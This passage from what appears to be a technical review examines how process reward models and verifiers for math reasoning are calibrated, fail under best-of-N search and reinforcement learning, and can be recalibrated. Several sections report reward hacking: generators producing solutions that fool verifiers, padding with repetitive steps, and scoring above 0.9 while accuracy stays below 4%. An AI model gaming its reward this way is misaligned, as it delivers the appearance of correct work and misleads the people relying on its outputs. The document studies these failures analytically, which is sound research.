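On ProcessBench, a PRM trained on the surviving solutions did much better than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as well as one trained on all the judge labels, with 40% of the data. This suggests that the discarded rollout labels were harmful, but it doesn't establish that rollouts improve on a judge's accuracy. Filtering by agreement also keeps a false label when the judge misses an error and the generator repairs it, because both methods then label the step correct. Plausible errors are the most likely to survive this way, and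 Agrawal and colleagues found that PRMs overrate the same kind of error.

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning even when no error has been repaired. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), four annotators examined 680 solutions by a small Qwen model whose training had rewarded only right answers. They sorted the unsound solutions with right answers into six types. In the most common type, with 34 cases, the model applied an operation without checking its conditions, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. Another 22 cases relied on a numerical coincidence, like canceling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, the correct result appeared after steps that didn't lead to it, which the paper calls a miracle step.

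Memorized answers may explain some of these miracle steps. When the model had to answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely answers in 83% of the miracle-step cases, compared with 63% of the other unsound cases. This is only a correlation, and easily guessed answers could also produce it. But if a generator can recall an answer, its rollouts can succeed from almost any prefix, even a nonsensical one, and every step in that prefix will get a good label.

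Verifiers often fail to catch such solutions. The paper tested ReasonFlux-PRM-7B, a PRM designed for responses in which a model reconsiders its work. This PRM detected unsound solutions with an F1 score of only 0.38, even with the most favourable cutoff, which treated any score below 1.0 as a sign of a flaw. The paper's own verifier, which marks each solution against criteria written for that problem, reached 0.69, but 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were unsound.

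More capable generators make these mistakes less often but still make them. On 32 problems that the small model had solved only with unsound reasoning, GPT-5's reasoning was unsound in 4 of its 29 right answers and o4-mini's in 12 of its 25. Because the problems were selected this way, these rates are much higher than one should expect on ordinary problems.

### Labels from a different generator

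If the score is meant to be a success probability, a PRM can learn its labels perfectly and still be wrong about the generator it is used with. Let A be the generator that produced the rollout labels and B the one whose solutions the PRM now scores. Qiao and colleagues split the error in the score pₜ into two parts:

pₜ − qₜ(B) = [pₜ − qₜ(A)] + [qₜ(A) − qₜ(B)].

The first bracket is the PRM's error in estimating the chance that A, the generator behind its labels, succeeds from a prefix. The second is the difference between A's and B's chances of success from that prefix. Suppose a PRM scores a prefix 0.8, and A succeeds from there 70% of the time but B only 30%. The score is 0.5 too high for B, of which 0.1 is the PRM's error and 0.4 is the difference between the generators. More labels from A could remove the PRM's error but not the difference between the generators.

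To examine the first part, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on problems with images and compared its scores with held-out rollout labels from the same source. The errors were spread around zero on a type of problem included in training, but were substantially larger on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems excluded from training. The generator behind the labels was not a factor in either test, so the larger errors show that the PRM failed to generalise to unfamiliar problems.

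They examined the second part with a weaker generator, InternVL2.5-2B, which completed each prefix 16 times. The scores were mostly too high, even on UniGeo, a set of geometry problems that the training data covered. The UniGeo result is the better evidence for the generator's effect, because the PRM's own error should be fairly small on familiar problems. The overestimation was greater on MathVision, but those problems were also unfamiliar, so both parts of the error could contribute.

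A weak generator doesn't seem to fully explain the overestimates on MathVision. In the paper's main experiments, the larger InternVL3-8B wrote and completed the solutions, and overestimates still made up 95% of an ordinary PRM's Brier score. Either the PRM overestimated success on unfamiliar problems in general, or its labels came from a generator even stronger than InternVL3-8B.

The second bracket can also be negative. If B is stronger than A, the scores should be too low, which may be why Math-Shepherd-7B mostly underestimated the two R1 generators on MATH problems in Ma and colleagues' tests. Calibration therefore depends on how closely A resembles B, not on how strong A is.

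A PRM that has learned generator A's chances of success will be miscalibrated for generator B if B's chances differ. If B's chances were lower by the same amount everywhere, the PRM would still rank prefixes correctly for B. But suppose A succeeds 90% of the time from a terse prefix and 85% of the time from a detailed one, while B, which needs more help, succeeds 20% and 60% of the time. The PRM will then score the terse prefix higher, even though B is more likely to succeed from the detailed one.

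None of this applies directly to a PRM that estimates step correctness, but a new generator can still make it less accurate by writing in an unfamiliar style or making unfamiliar mistakes.

### Plausible wording and missing knowledge

Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that PRMs reward fluency and local plausibility more than correctness. Acceptance rates can't show this, since a PRM may accept a fluent wrong step because it fails to detect the mistake. A proper test would keep the content fixed and change the wording.

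*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a related problem in ordinary reward models trained on human preferences. It found that these models tend to give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of their quality. If stated confidence has little to do with being right, this preference weakens discrimination, because it raises a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one. The finding bears less directly on calibration, since these reward scores aren't probabilities of correctness.

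It is unclear whether PRMs share this weakness. In the PRMBench results given earlier, the Qwen PRM accepted wrong steps about half as often when the planted error was a confidently stated falsehood as when it was a missing condition. The benchmark has no hesitant versions of the same falsehoods, so these figures don't measure the effect of confidence. They do suggest that the Qwen PRM is worse at detecting omissions than false statements, even confident ones.

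A verifier may also give a step a high score because the step is consistent with earlier ones. In the prime-factor example, naming 481 as the largest factor follows from the earlier claim that 481 is prime, so whether a high score for that step is a mistake depends on the convention for labelling steps after an error. The earlier claim itself is wrong under any convention. To reject it, the verifier must have learned that 481 = 13 × 37 or work it out, and a PRM that scores every step in one pass cannot write out trial divisions. This may partly explain why longer reasoning helped gpt-oss-120B on Hard2Verify.

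In programming, the missing information may not be in the text. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that their judge can't identify which edge case will fail a hidden test. Suppose 100 programs look equally good to a judge that can't run them, and 74 pass the tests. The judge can't discriminate between those 74 and the other 26, but it could still be calibrated by giving every program a score of 0.74.

Their judge instead gave scores above 0.9 to a group of programs, only 74% of which were correct. The judge couldn't run code, which explains why it couldn't pick out the failures, but not why it underestimated their number. To underestimate the failures, it would also need to have learned from programs that failed less often, or from tests that were easier to pass.

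## What happens when search or training selects for high scores?

The programs that Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge overrated were ordinary samples that had not been selected for their scores. Best-of-N search, by contrast, returns only the highest-scoring of N solutions, and reinforcement learning trains the generator to write more of whatever scores well. Either can turn a few overrated solutions into a large share of the output, and can make a verifier miscalibrated on that output even if it was calibrated on unselected samples.

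### The best-of-N ceiling

Agrawal and colleagues work out the effect for the simplest kind of verifier, one that accepts or rejects a whole solution. Let p be the share of the generator's solutions to a problem that are correct, and a the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. Suppose for now that it accepts every correct one. Best-of-N then returns a random accepted solution, if there is one, and the chance that it is correct is the verifier's precision. By the earlier formula, with solutions in place of steps, this is

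p / (p + (1 − p)a).

The formula doesn't contain N. More samples make it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one, but they don't change the proportion of correct solutions among those it accepts. Accuracy therefore rises with N towards that proportion and levels off.

With a = 0.2 and p = 0.3, the ceiling is 0.3/0.44, or 68%, and eight samples are enough to get within a percentage point of it. With p = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.05/0.24, or 21%. The verifier helps in both cases, since a single sample would be correct only 30% or 5% of the time. But on the harder problem, about four in five returned solutions are wrong, no matter how many samples the generator writes.

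Missing correct solutions does less harm when the verifier accepts no wrong ones. Suppose p is again 0.05 and the verifier misses half of the correct solutions. It accepts one solution in 40, and every solution it accepts is correct. The chance of at least one acceptance is 92% with a hundred samples and 99% with two hundred. The misses increase the number of samples needed, but the ceiling is still 100%. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that PRM training should focus on reducing false positives.

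That asymmetry is complete only if the false-positive rate is zero. If the verifier misses a share m of the correct solutions and also accepts some wrong ones, their general formula gives a ceiling of

p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)a).

With p = 0.3 and a = 0.2, missing half of the correct solutions lowers the ceiling from 68% to 52%. For a given p, the ceiling depends only on the ratio a/(1 − m), the acceptance rate for wrong solutions divided by the rate for correct ones. Making a verifier stricter raises the ceiling only if it lowers this ratio. On PRMBench, the ratio is about 0.5 for both GPT-4o and GenPRM-7B. If the two models accepted whole solutions at the same rates as they accept steps, both would have a ceiling of 46% at p = 0.3, even though their false-positive rates are 42% and 26%.

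### When the scores are continuous

Most PRMs give scores instead of verdicts, and as N grows, the winning solution's score moves toward the top of the range. Accuracy on a problem then approaches the share of correct solutions among those with the highest scores. Let f₁(s) and f₀(s) describe how common a score s is among correct and wrong solutions. The ratio f₀(s)/f₁(s) at the top of the range replaces a in the first formula. If this ratio shrinks to zero, accuracy tends to 100%, even if the verifier scores most wrong solutions above 0.5. If wrong solutions dominate the top of the range, accuracy eventually falls.

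Even a few overrated wrong solutions can make best-of-n selection much less accurate as n grows. Suppose a verifier scores solutions to a problem, 30% of which are correct. One solution in 1,000 is wrong but contains something that earns the top score, and the verifier ranks every correct solution above all the other wrong ones. Best-of-10 is then right 96% of the time, best-of-100 about 90% and best-of-1,000 only 37%. The overrated solutions are just 0.14% of the wrong ones and add at most 0.001 to the ECE, so this drop would be hard to predict from the false-positive rate or the ECE.

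*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), an OpenAI paper and one of the first studies of learned verifiers, found that too large a search reduced accuracy. The researchers trained a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to predict whether a solution to a grade-school problem would reach the right answer. Accuracy improved as the verifier ranked more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They suggest that a larger search is more likely to find "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", and they used 100 solutions in most of their tests. A verifier that only accepts or rejects solutions can't produce this decline as long as the solutions it accepts are correct more often than the ones it rejects. Cobbe and colleagues also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than the reverse, which made them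 suspect that verifiers often rely on coarse heuristics. A larger search would be more likely to find wrong solutions that satisfy such heuristics.

Newer experiments show plateaus as well as declines. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote up to 128 solutions to each MATH500 problem. The share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 74% with 8 solutions to 90% with 128. The accuracy of the solutions that an ordinary PRM selected stayed between 54% and 55%, so the PRM didn't pick the additional right answers. With one version of the paper's own verifier, trained without labels for the location of the first error, accuracy fell steadily from 47% with 8 solutions to 38% with 128. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, the ordinary PRM's accuracy was still rising at 128, probably because small samples often contained no right answer.

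Guided search selects which paths to keep after every step, so if a wrong step scores well early on, every surviving path may contain it before a later step reveals the mistake. In the same paper's search experiments on MATH500, increasing the number of candidate paths from 20 to 100 improved results with the ordinary PRM by about one point at most.

### How selection can make a calibrated verifier overconfident

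The ceiling concerns accuracy on one problem, but across many problems, selection can also change what a score means. Suppose half the problems are easy and the generator gets 70% of its samples right on them, while the other half are hard and it gets 10% right. On both kinds of problem, a verifier marks 90% of correct samples and 30% of wrong ones "high".

| Share of samples | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
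|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and marked high | 63% | 9% | 36% |
| Wrong and marked high | 9% | 27% | 18% |
| Correct among those marked high | 87.5% | 25% | 67% |

If a "high" sample scores 0.67 and a "low" one scores 0.09, the verifier is calibrated over all samples. Selecting one high sample per problem counts easy and hard problems equally, so accuracy is the average of 87.5% on easy problems and 25% on hard ones, or 56%. The selected samples still score 0.67, so the verifier is overconfident on them by about ten percentage points, even though its scores haven't changed.

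Among problems with at least one high-scoring sample, accuracy falls from 67% with one solution per problem to 63% with two, 59% with four and 56% with sixteen. It falls because easy problems supply two thirds of the high-scoring samples but make up only half of the problems. When the generator writes one solution per problem, a high score is partly evidence that the problem is easy. When it writes many, almost every hard problem also gets a high-scoring sample, so finding one no longer suggests that the problem is easy.

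Selection still helps here, since only 40% of unselected samples are correct. But a person who reads 0.67 as the chance that the returned answer is right will be misled, especially on hard problems, where that chance is 25%.

Calibration within each problem would prevent this. If the verifier gave high samples 0.875 on easy problems and 0.25 on hard ones, the selected samples' average score would be 56%, the same as their accuracy. More generally, suppose that for each problem and every score s, a fraction s of the solutions with that score are correct, and that the generator samples solutions independently. Best-of-N chooses by score alone, so it doesn't favour wrong solutions over correct ones with the same score, and the selected solution's score remains accurate for any N.

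### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know a closely related effect. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which three options are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. With ten such options, the average shortfall is 1.54.

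To prove this, call the chosen option c and the truly best option b. c's estimate is at least as high as b's, and its true value is at most b's, so c's overestimate is at least as large as b's. Because the estimates are unbiased, b's overestimate averages zero, so c's must average zero or more.

The curse doesn't arise if the person always picks the truly best option, and it weakens as the options move apart. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54. When they are spaced three standard deviations apart, it is 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction to the paper, which originally gave 0.22 and 0.00 because of a simulation error. Errors shared by all the options also matter less, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect the choice.

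To avoid the curse without knowing which option is best, Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with prior information and ranking the options by posterior mean, the expected true value given everything observed. If the prior probabilities are right, the chosen option is worth what its posterior mean predicts on average. Ben-Haim objects that it is often unclear where those probabilities should come from.

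Estimates are unbiased if options worth 10 receive an average estimate of 10, and calibrated if options estimated at 10 are worth 10 on average. Posterior means are calibrated in this sense. A calibrated score is therefore already protected against the curse, but only with respect to the information used to calibrate it. In the two-difficulty example, the scores are calibrated over all problems together, but selection takes one sample from each problem. The scores behave like posterior means that ignore which problem a solution answers.

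A real PRM would have to be calibrated within each problem up to the very top of its score range, because a large search selects solutions from there. Few labelled solutions score that high, so a calibration test on ordinary samples provides little evidence about that region.

### From selecting solutions to training the generator

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original generator. For the standard form of this penalty, Agrawal and colleagues quote a known formula for the result of complete training. If r is the reward for a piece of text and k the strength of the penalty, then

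new probability ∝ original probability × e^(r/k).

When a verifier gives whole solutions a reward of 1 or 0, training multiplies the probability of every accepted solution by the same factor, so the proportion of correct solutions among them stays the same. As the penalty weakens, accuracy approaches the best-of-N ceiling.

Continuous rewards can do much more damage. Agnihotri and Kapoor set k to 0.001, as does *Linking Process to Outcome*. At that strength, a reward higher by 0.1 multiplies a solution's probability by e¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁴³. A fully trained generator would write almost only the highest-scoring solutions, including some that it originally produced once in a million attempts. A best-of-400 sample would almost never include one of those. Real training runs stop long before this point, and the generator may also learn general habits from the rewards instead of following the formula.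 Whether a verifier stays calibrated during training therefore has to be measured.

Agnihotri and Kapoor measured what happens when training selects for high scores from their decision model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small generator, on mathematics problems for 100 updates. In each update, it wrote eight answers to each of 32 problems, and training made an answer more likely if its reward exceeded the average for its group of eight. The reward was the decision model's probability that the final answer was correct, after the one-time adjustment described earlier. They also checked all 25,600 answers against the answer key but did not use the results in training. In a second run, the reward came from the judge that reads token probabilities from the same underlying model, with the same kind of adjustment.

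| | Decision model | Judge, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ECE during training | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Generator's MATH500 accuracy afterwards | 76.8% | 75.5% |

The gap between the decision model's average score and the generator's accuracy didn't grow over the 100 updates. When trained on the decision model's scores, the generator improved from 72.2% on MATH500 to almost exactly the 76.9% it reached when trained on the answer key. Random rewards brought it only to 72.8%. Its solutions became about a quarter longer with either the decision model or the answer key, so the added length isn't evidence that the generator learned to exploit the decision model.

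In the separate run on hard problems, the scores were overconfident, averaging 0.28 when 17% of the answers were correct. This looks more like the effect of a different base rate than of the generator learning to produce wrong answers that pass as correct, because the share of wrong answers that the decision model marked correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout the run. About 36% of the answers used for the adjustment had been correct. The generator did better than that on the full set of problems, where the scores were too low, and worse on the hard ones, where they were too high, as a change in base rate would predict.

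The hard run also provides real numbers for the ceiling formula. At a cutoff of 0.5, the decision model accepted 65% of the correct answers. With p = 0.17 and a false-positive rate of about 9.5%, this means about 58% of the answers it accepted were correct. These figures pool answers across problems, and taking one accepted answer per problem could well give a lower percentage, as in the two-difficulty example.

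This evidence is encouraging, but the test was mild. Training used 100 updates of 32 problems each, or 3,200 in total, fewer than the 5,584 in the training set, so the generator probably saw no problem twice and had little opportunity to learn what the judge overrates. The judge was also about 15 times the generator's size. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each experiment once, only on mathematics, and tested a verifier from their own company.

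By contrast, *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) reports that generators trained on PRM rewards for AIME problems reached rewards above 0.9 while their accuracy stayed below 4%.

### Why some rewards come apart from accuracy

One difference is what earns the reward. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's main run, the reward depended on a question about whether the final answer was correct, worded so that a missing answer counted as incorrect. A generator could therefore gain nothing by writing true but useless steps. A PRM that estimates step correctness should give high scores to such steps, like the remark about 100° in the trigonometry problem. As in the comparisons with success rates, a high PRM reward with few right answers doesn't by itself prove that the PRM is miscalibrated about steps.

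*Linking Process to Outcome* examines such failures more closely. Its verifier, the conditional reward model (CRM), estimates for each step the probability h that the solution goes wrong there, given that it had not gone wrong earlier. The product of (1 − h) over all steps is the estimated probability that the final answer is correct, and training fits this product to the actual outcomes. The reward for a step is ln(1 − h), so a solution's rewards sum to the logarithm of that probability.

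The paper used several verifiers, all trained on the same data, to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator without an answer key. With the ordinary PRM, the reward rose quickly while accuracy fell, and the solutions became repetitive. In one example, the generator correctly finds that the fifth term of an arithmetic sequence is 9, which makes the sum of the first nine terms 81. It then writes 9 · 99 and repeats fragments such as "Let's solve the first 9 terms". The multiplication is wrong, but the fragments after it contain no false statement for a verifier of step correctness to reject.

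Adding up step scores can reward repetition. Ten steps scored 0.95 total 9.5, while forty steps scored 0.8 total 32, even though the longer solution is more likely to contain an error. Adding the logarithms of the scores instead gives totals of −0.5 and −8.9. No step can then add a positive amount, so padding cannot raise the total.

The paper tested how much the logarithm matters by applying it to the ordinary PRM and removing it from CRM:

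| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6% | 10.0% |
| Ordinary PRM, logarithm of the score | 71.4% | 16.6% |
| CRM without the logarithm, 1 − h | 71.4% | 13.3% |
| CRM, ln(1 − h) | 77.8% | 43.3% |
| Answer key | 76.2% | 30.0% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so those percentages are rough, but the MATH500 results show the same pattern. The two CRM runs are the most informative comparison because they used the same estimates of h. The estimates were therefore equally well calibrated at the start of both runs, but one reward held up and the other failed. This means that calibration on a fixed set of solutions isn't enough to determine whether a reward built from the scores is safe to train on.

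The logarithm isn't enough either, since adding it to the ordinary PRM didn't prevent collapse. In both altered versions, the solutions became very short instead of very long. This makes sense for the PRM with logarithms, because every extra step lowers the total reward, so the highest-scoring solution has hardly any steps. CRM also penalises every step, but its scores were fitted to final outcomes, so a solution that stops without an answer should lose more reward than it gains by being short. The collapse of CRM without the logarithm is harder to explain, since adding up positive rewards should favour length, so the incentive to pad can't be the full explanation.

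Better calibration doesn't seem to explain why scores didn't rise faster than accuracy in Agnihotri and Kapoor's run. The judge that read token probabilities had nearly twice the ECE, but its scores didn't outpace accuracy either, and the difference between the two trained generators was within the noise. Their training method helps explain this. It subtracts the average reward of the eight answers to a problem, so an overestimate shared by all eight cancels out. Scores that were 0.1 too high everywhere would mislead a reader but leave the training unchanged. Training depends much more on how well the verifier separates right from wrong answers to the same problem.

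Difficulty probably contributes too. If a generator solves a problem once in a hundred attempts and the verifier accepts 10% of wrong solutions, at most about 9% of the accepted solutions are correct, even if the verifier accepts every correct one. Most of the rewarded solutions are then wrong from the first update, before the generator has learned to exploit the verifier. Agnihotri and Kapoor's results are in the same direction, but the effect is smaller. On the hard problems, the generator trained with the decision model's scores finished at 74.1% on MATH500, against 75.3% with the answer key, a gap that could be due to chance.

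Training length is a weaker explanation for the contrast, at least for the ordinary PRM in *Linking Process to Outcome*, because accuracy collapsed early in that run. None of the three papers compares a PRM with a judge of final answers on the same generator and problems, so it is unclear how much of the contrast comes from the kind of score, the difficulty of the problems or the relative size of the verifier.

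## Can the scores be corrected?

A developer whose verifier overrates wrong steps can recalibrate its scores to match observed frequencies, or retrain it to better distinguish wrong steps from correct ones. A method that achieves one of these may not achieve the other.

### What an adjustment leaves unchanged

The simplest recalibration replaces every score s with g(s), where g is a strictly increasing function fitted to labelled examples. This leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. It also leaves the best-of-N choice unchanged if each solution has a single score. Someone who reviews the 100 lowest-scoring steps will review the same steps and find the same errors as before. Recalibration can lower an overconfident 0.95 to a more accurate 0.6, but a wrong step that outranked a correct one will still outrank it.

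The Brier score can be split to show how much an adjustment could achieve. Let f again be the share of steps with score s that are correct, and π the base rate. Averaging the earlier expression, (s − f)² + f(1 − f), over all steps gives

Brier score = E[(s − f)²] + π(1 − π) − Var(f).

The term E[(s − f)²] measures miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated verifier. The term π(1 − π) depends only on the material being scored. Var(f) measures discrimination, since it is large when some scores go mostly to correct steps and others mostly to wrong ones. A strictly increasing adjustment does not change which steps share a score, so f and Var(f) stay the same, and miscalibration is the only term the adjustment can reduce.

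In Agnihotri and Kapoor's ProcessBench test, adjustment cut the Brier score from 0.122 to 0.058 for the judge that reads token probabilities, so more than half of the original score was miscalibration. Their decision model's score fell only from 0.051 to 0.041. Both verifiers were nearly calibrated after adjustment, so the remaining difference of 0.017 between their scores is almost entirely a difference in discrimination, which further adjustment of this kind could not remove.

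Park and colleagues consider ReasonEval-7B fairly well calibrated already, and recalibration does not address its main problem, which is that it chooses poorly among solutions. When ReasonEval-7B picked one of 64 solutions by R1-Llama-8B to each MATH500 problem, accuracy was 53%, compared with 67% for a single solution chosen at random.

Rankings can change when a method combines several adjusted scores. Suppose the first solution has steps scored 0.9 and 0.9, and the second has steps scored 0.99 and 0.8. The products are 0.81 and 0.79, so the first ranks higher. Halving the log-odds of each score, a strictly increasing adjustment, gives 0.75 and 0.75 for the first solution and 0.91 and 0.67 for the second. The products are now 0.56 and 0.61, so the second ranks higher. Ranking solutions by their minimum or last score avoids this reversal.

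### Fitting a curve to the scores

Four standard methods fit a curve that maps old scores to new ones. In the formulas, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)) is the log-odds of a score, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T, so the new score is σ(logit(s)/T). The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest error on labelled data. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. A score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 however large T is, so the method is unsuitable for a PRM that gives 0.95 to prefixes from which the generator almost never succeeds.

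Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, and replaces each score s with σ(a · logit(s) + b). Changing b can move scores across 0.5. It also makes exactly the correction that Bayes' theorem requires when only the base rate changes. In the earlier example, where the share of correct steps fell from 86% to 20%, the right values are a = 1 and b = −3.2, which turn a score of 0.95 into 0.44.

Isotonic regression assumes only that the curve never falls. Suppose three equally large groups of steps score 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95, and that 50%, 70% and 60% of them are correct. The top two groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them, and the new scores are 0.5, 0.65 and 0.65. The tie loses some of the original ranking. Histogram binning divides the range of scores into bins of equal width and replaces each score with the observed frequency in its bin. With bins narrow enough to separate the three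 groups, the new scores would be 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, which reverses the order of the top two. Both methods can correct irregular errors but generally need more labels than a fit with one or two parameters.

### When a fit transfers

Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted their Platt curves on 1,024 answers to MATH problems and applied them unchanged to four other domains. The table gives the ECE before and after.

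| Domain | Decision model, before | Decision model, after | Token-probability judge, before | Token-probability judge, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.096 | 0.074 | 0.094 | 0.115 |
| Following instructions | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.199 | 0.300 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.118 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.110 |
| Programming | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.211 | 0.233 |

The fit improved the decision model and worsened the judge in all four domains. On the MATH answers used for fitting, the judge improved more (from 0.133 to 0.062) than the decision model (from 0.084 to 0.048). A large improvement on the fitting data therefore did not mean that the fit would work elsewhere.

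The fitted values of a and b may explain this. For the decision model, a was 1.04 and b was −0.56, which is almost a pure shift, while the judge's a was 0.72 and its b was −0.80. Both curves lower nearly every score, but the judge's lowers high scores much more. A raw 0.9 becomes 0.85 for the decision model and 0.69 for the judge. Outside mathematics, the judge's scores probably did not need to be lowered nearly that much.

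New labels from the target domain helped further. Refitting the decision model's curve on 100 programming answers cut its ECE on programming from 0.142 to 0.090, and refitting it on 100 science answers cut its ECE on science from 0.088 to 0.075. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest also refitting on new labels for hard mathematics problems, where their frozen fit left the scores too high, but they have not tried it.

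Park and colleagues fitted temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning to the Qwen PRM, using success rates on problems from MATH's training set. These methods often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances of success the PRM overestimated fairly consistently. They typically failed on AIME. A correction based only on the score treats a 0.95 on an AIME problem the same as a 0.95 on a MATH problem, even if their success rates differ widely.

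### Predicting a range of success rates

Park and colleagues' own method fine-tunes a small number of the PRM's weights, so that the new score can depend on the kind of problem and the position of the step as well as the old score. For each prefix, the fine-tuned PRM estimates the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the success probability, given the features of the prefix that the PRM can detect. If the estimated 10% quantile is 0.3, nine in ten such prefixes should have a success probability of at least 0.3.

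For a quantile level β, a prediction r and an observed success rate p, the loss is

β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p).

At β = 0.1, the loss from predicting 0.2 too high is nine times the loss from predicting 0.2 too low. A small increase in r raises the loss at rate 1 − β for prefixes whose success rate is below r and lowers it at rate β for those above. The two effects balance when a share β of the success rates lie below r, which means r is the β-quantile.

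Generating the training data takes a lot of computation. For each generator, Park and colleagues applied the sampling procedure from their calibration test to 500 training problems. With eight solutions per problem, 20 steps per solution and eight continuations per step, this takes about 640,000 continuations. The result is specific to one generator, which is an advantage if the score is meant to be that generator's chance of success.

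On AIME, which was not used in the fine-tuning, the ECE fell from 0.24–0.51 to 0.10 or less for all six generators. The average calibration error, which weights all bins equally, stayed much higher.

| Generator | AIME problems solved | ECE after fine-tuning | Average calibration error after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 0.004 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 0.08 | 0.40 |
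| R1-Llama-8B | 7.8% | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8.9% | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 9.3% | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 14.1% | 0.07 | 0.13 |

A verifier that gave every AIME prefix a score of 0 would have an ECE roughly equal to the generator's success rate. For five of the six generators, that is about as low as the fine-tuned PRM's ECE, or lower. Fine-tuning brought the scores down to roughly the right level, but a low ECE on AIME is weak evidence that the PRM learned which prefixes will succeed. On MATH500, where success is common, ECE improved less, falling from 0.28 to 0.09 for Llama-3.2-1B but only from 0.16 to 0.14 for Qwen-2.5-1.5B.

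The new scores were useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. With the original scores, the rule described earlier drew about one solution per problem. With the 10% quantile instead, it drew 23% to 64% of the maximum of 64 solutions on MATH500 and was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than always drawing 64. It drew about four times as many solutions for the hardest problems as for the easiest. On AIME, it drew more than 90% of the maximum for every generator. Park and colleagues still used the original PRM to choose among the solutions, because choosing requires only a ranking.

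Ma and colleagues aimed to fix two weaknesses of this method. Its quantile levels are fixed during training, and because the loss treats each level separately, the predicted 10% quantile can come out above the 50% one. They instead use optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible overall. For single numbers, this preserves order, so the lowest tenth of one distribution moves to the lowest tenth of the other, and so on up. A map learned this way is therefore a whole quantile function, which gives the value at any level, and its quantiles can't cross. Ma and colleagues make the map depend on the PRM's internal state at each prefix. They leave the PRM unchanged and train the map on rollout data like Park and colleagues', from the same number of problems.

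With the Qwen PRM, the method lowered ECE by an average of 70% on MATH problems and 52% on AIME, compared with 47% and 25% for their version of quantile regression. The MATH figures overstate the improvement because most of the test problems were also used in training. On AIME, the ECE after transport was still between 0.09 and 0.42.

The comparison with quantile regression is not conclusive either. Ma and colleagues' version leaves the PRM's weights fixed and adds one layer. Its ECE on AIME was between 0.42 and 0.55, while Park and colleagues reported 0.10 or less for theirs. The papers' results for the uncorrected scores also differ, so their results can't be compared directly. Ma and colleagues also scored their own method by the mean of its predicted distribution but quantile regression by its median, and this choice affects calibration. If 60% of similar prefixes never succeed and 40%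 succeed nine times in ten, the calibrated score is the mean, 0.36, but the median is 0.

Optimal transport also made some scores worse. With Math-Shepherd-7B on AIME, the average ECE rose by 48%, and for R1-Qwen-7B it rose from 0.22 to 0.55. Ma and colleagues conclude that the method inherits the ranking quality of the PRM and can't recover good estimates from unreliable signals. It probably also mattered that Math-Shepherd-7B's scores on AIME were less wrong at the start, so an adjustment learned on easier problems was more likely to make them worse. Quantile regression also raised the ECE there, by slightly more.

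### Building uncertainty into the PRM

Li and colleagues train a new PRM, BetaPRM, to predict how reliable each of its scores is. The usual score μ estimates the success probability, and a second output κ, the concentration, sets how tightly the estimate clusters around μ. Together they define a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1, whose standard deviation is

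√(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1)).

For μ = 0.8, it is 0.18 if κ = 4 and 0.04 if κ = 99.

The training data record K successful rollouts out of 16 for each prefix. An ordinary PRM learns to predict the fraction K/16, while BetaPRM learns to assign a high probability to the count K under a Beta-binomial model. Suppose μ is 0.8 but only eight of the 16 rollouts succeed. If the success probability is fixed at exactly 0.8, this count has a probability of 0.6% and the loss is 5.2. With κ = 4, the probability rises to 3.4% and the loss falls to 3.4. Training therefore favours a low κ where μ tends to be wrong and a high κ where it tends to be right. An additional penalty on high κ when μ and K/16 differ strengthens this effect.

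This shows how uncertain each score is, but it doesn't correct a systematic bias in μ, because the ordinary loss with fractional labels already has its minimum at the true success probability. Li and colleagues used it in best-of-16 selection on four benchmarks of mathematical problems with images, choosing solutions by their average score minus a penalty for steps with a large standard deviation. Accuracy was 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points higher on average than with an ordinary PRM, depending on the base model. They also used the standard deviations to decide when to stop sampling and which partial solutions to continue, which saved 17% to 34% of the generated tokens and slightly raised accuracy.

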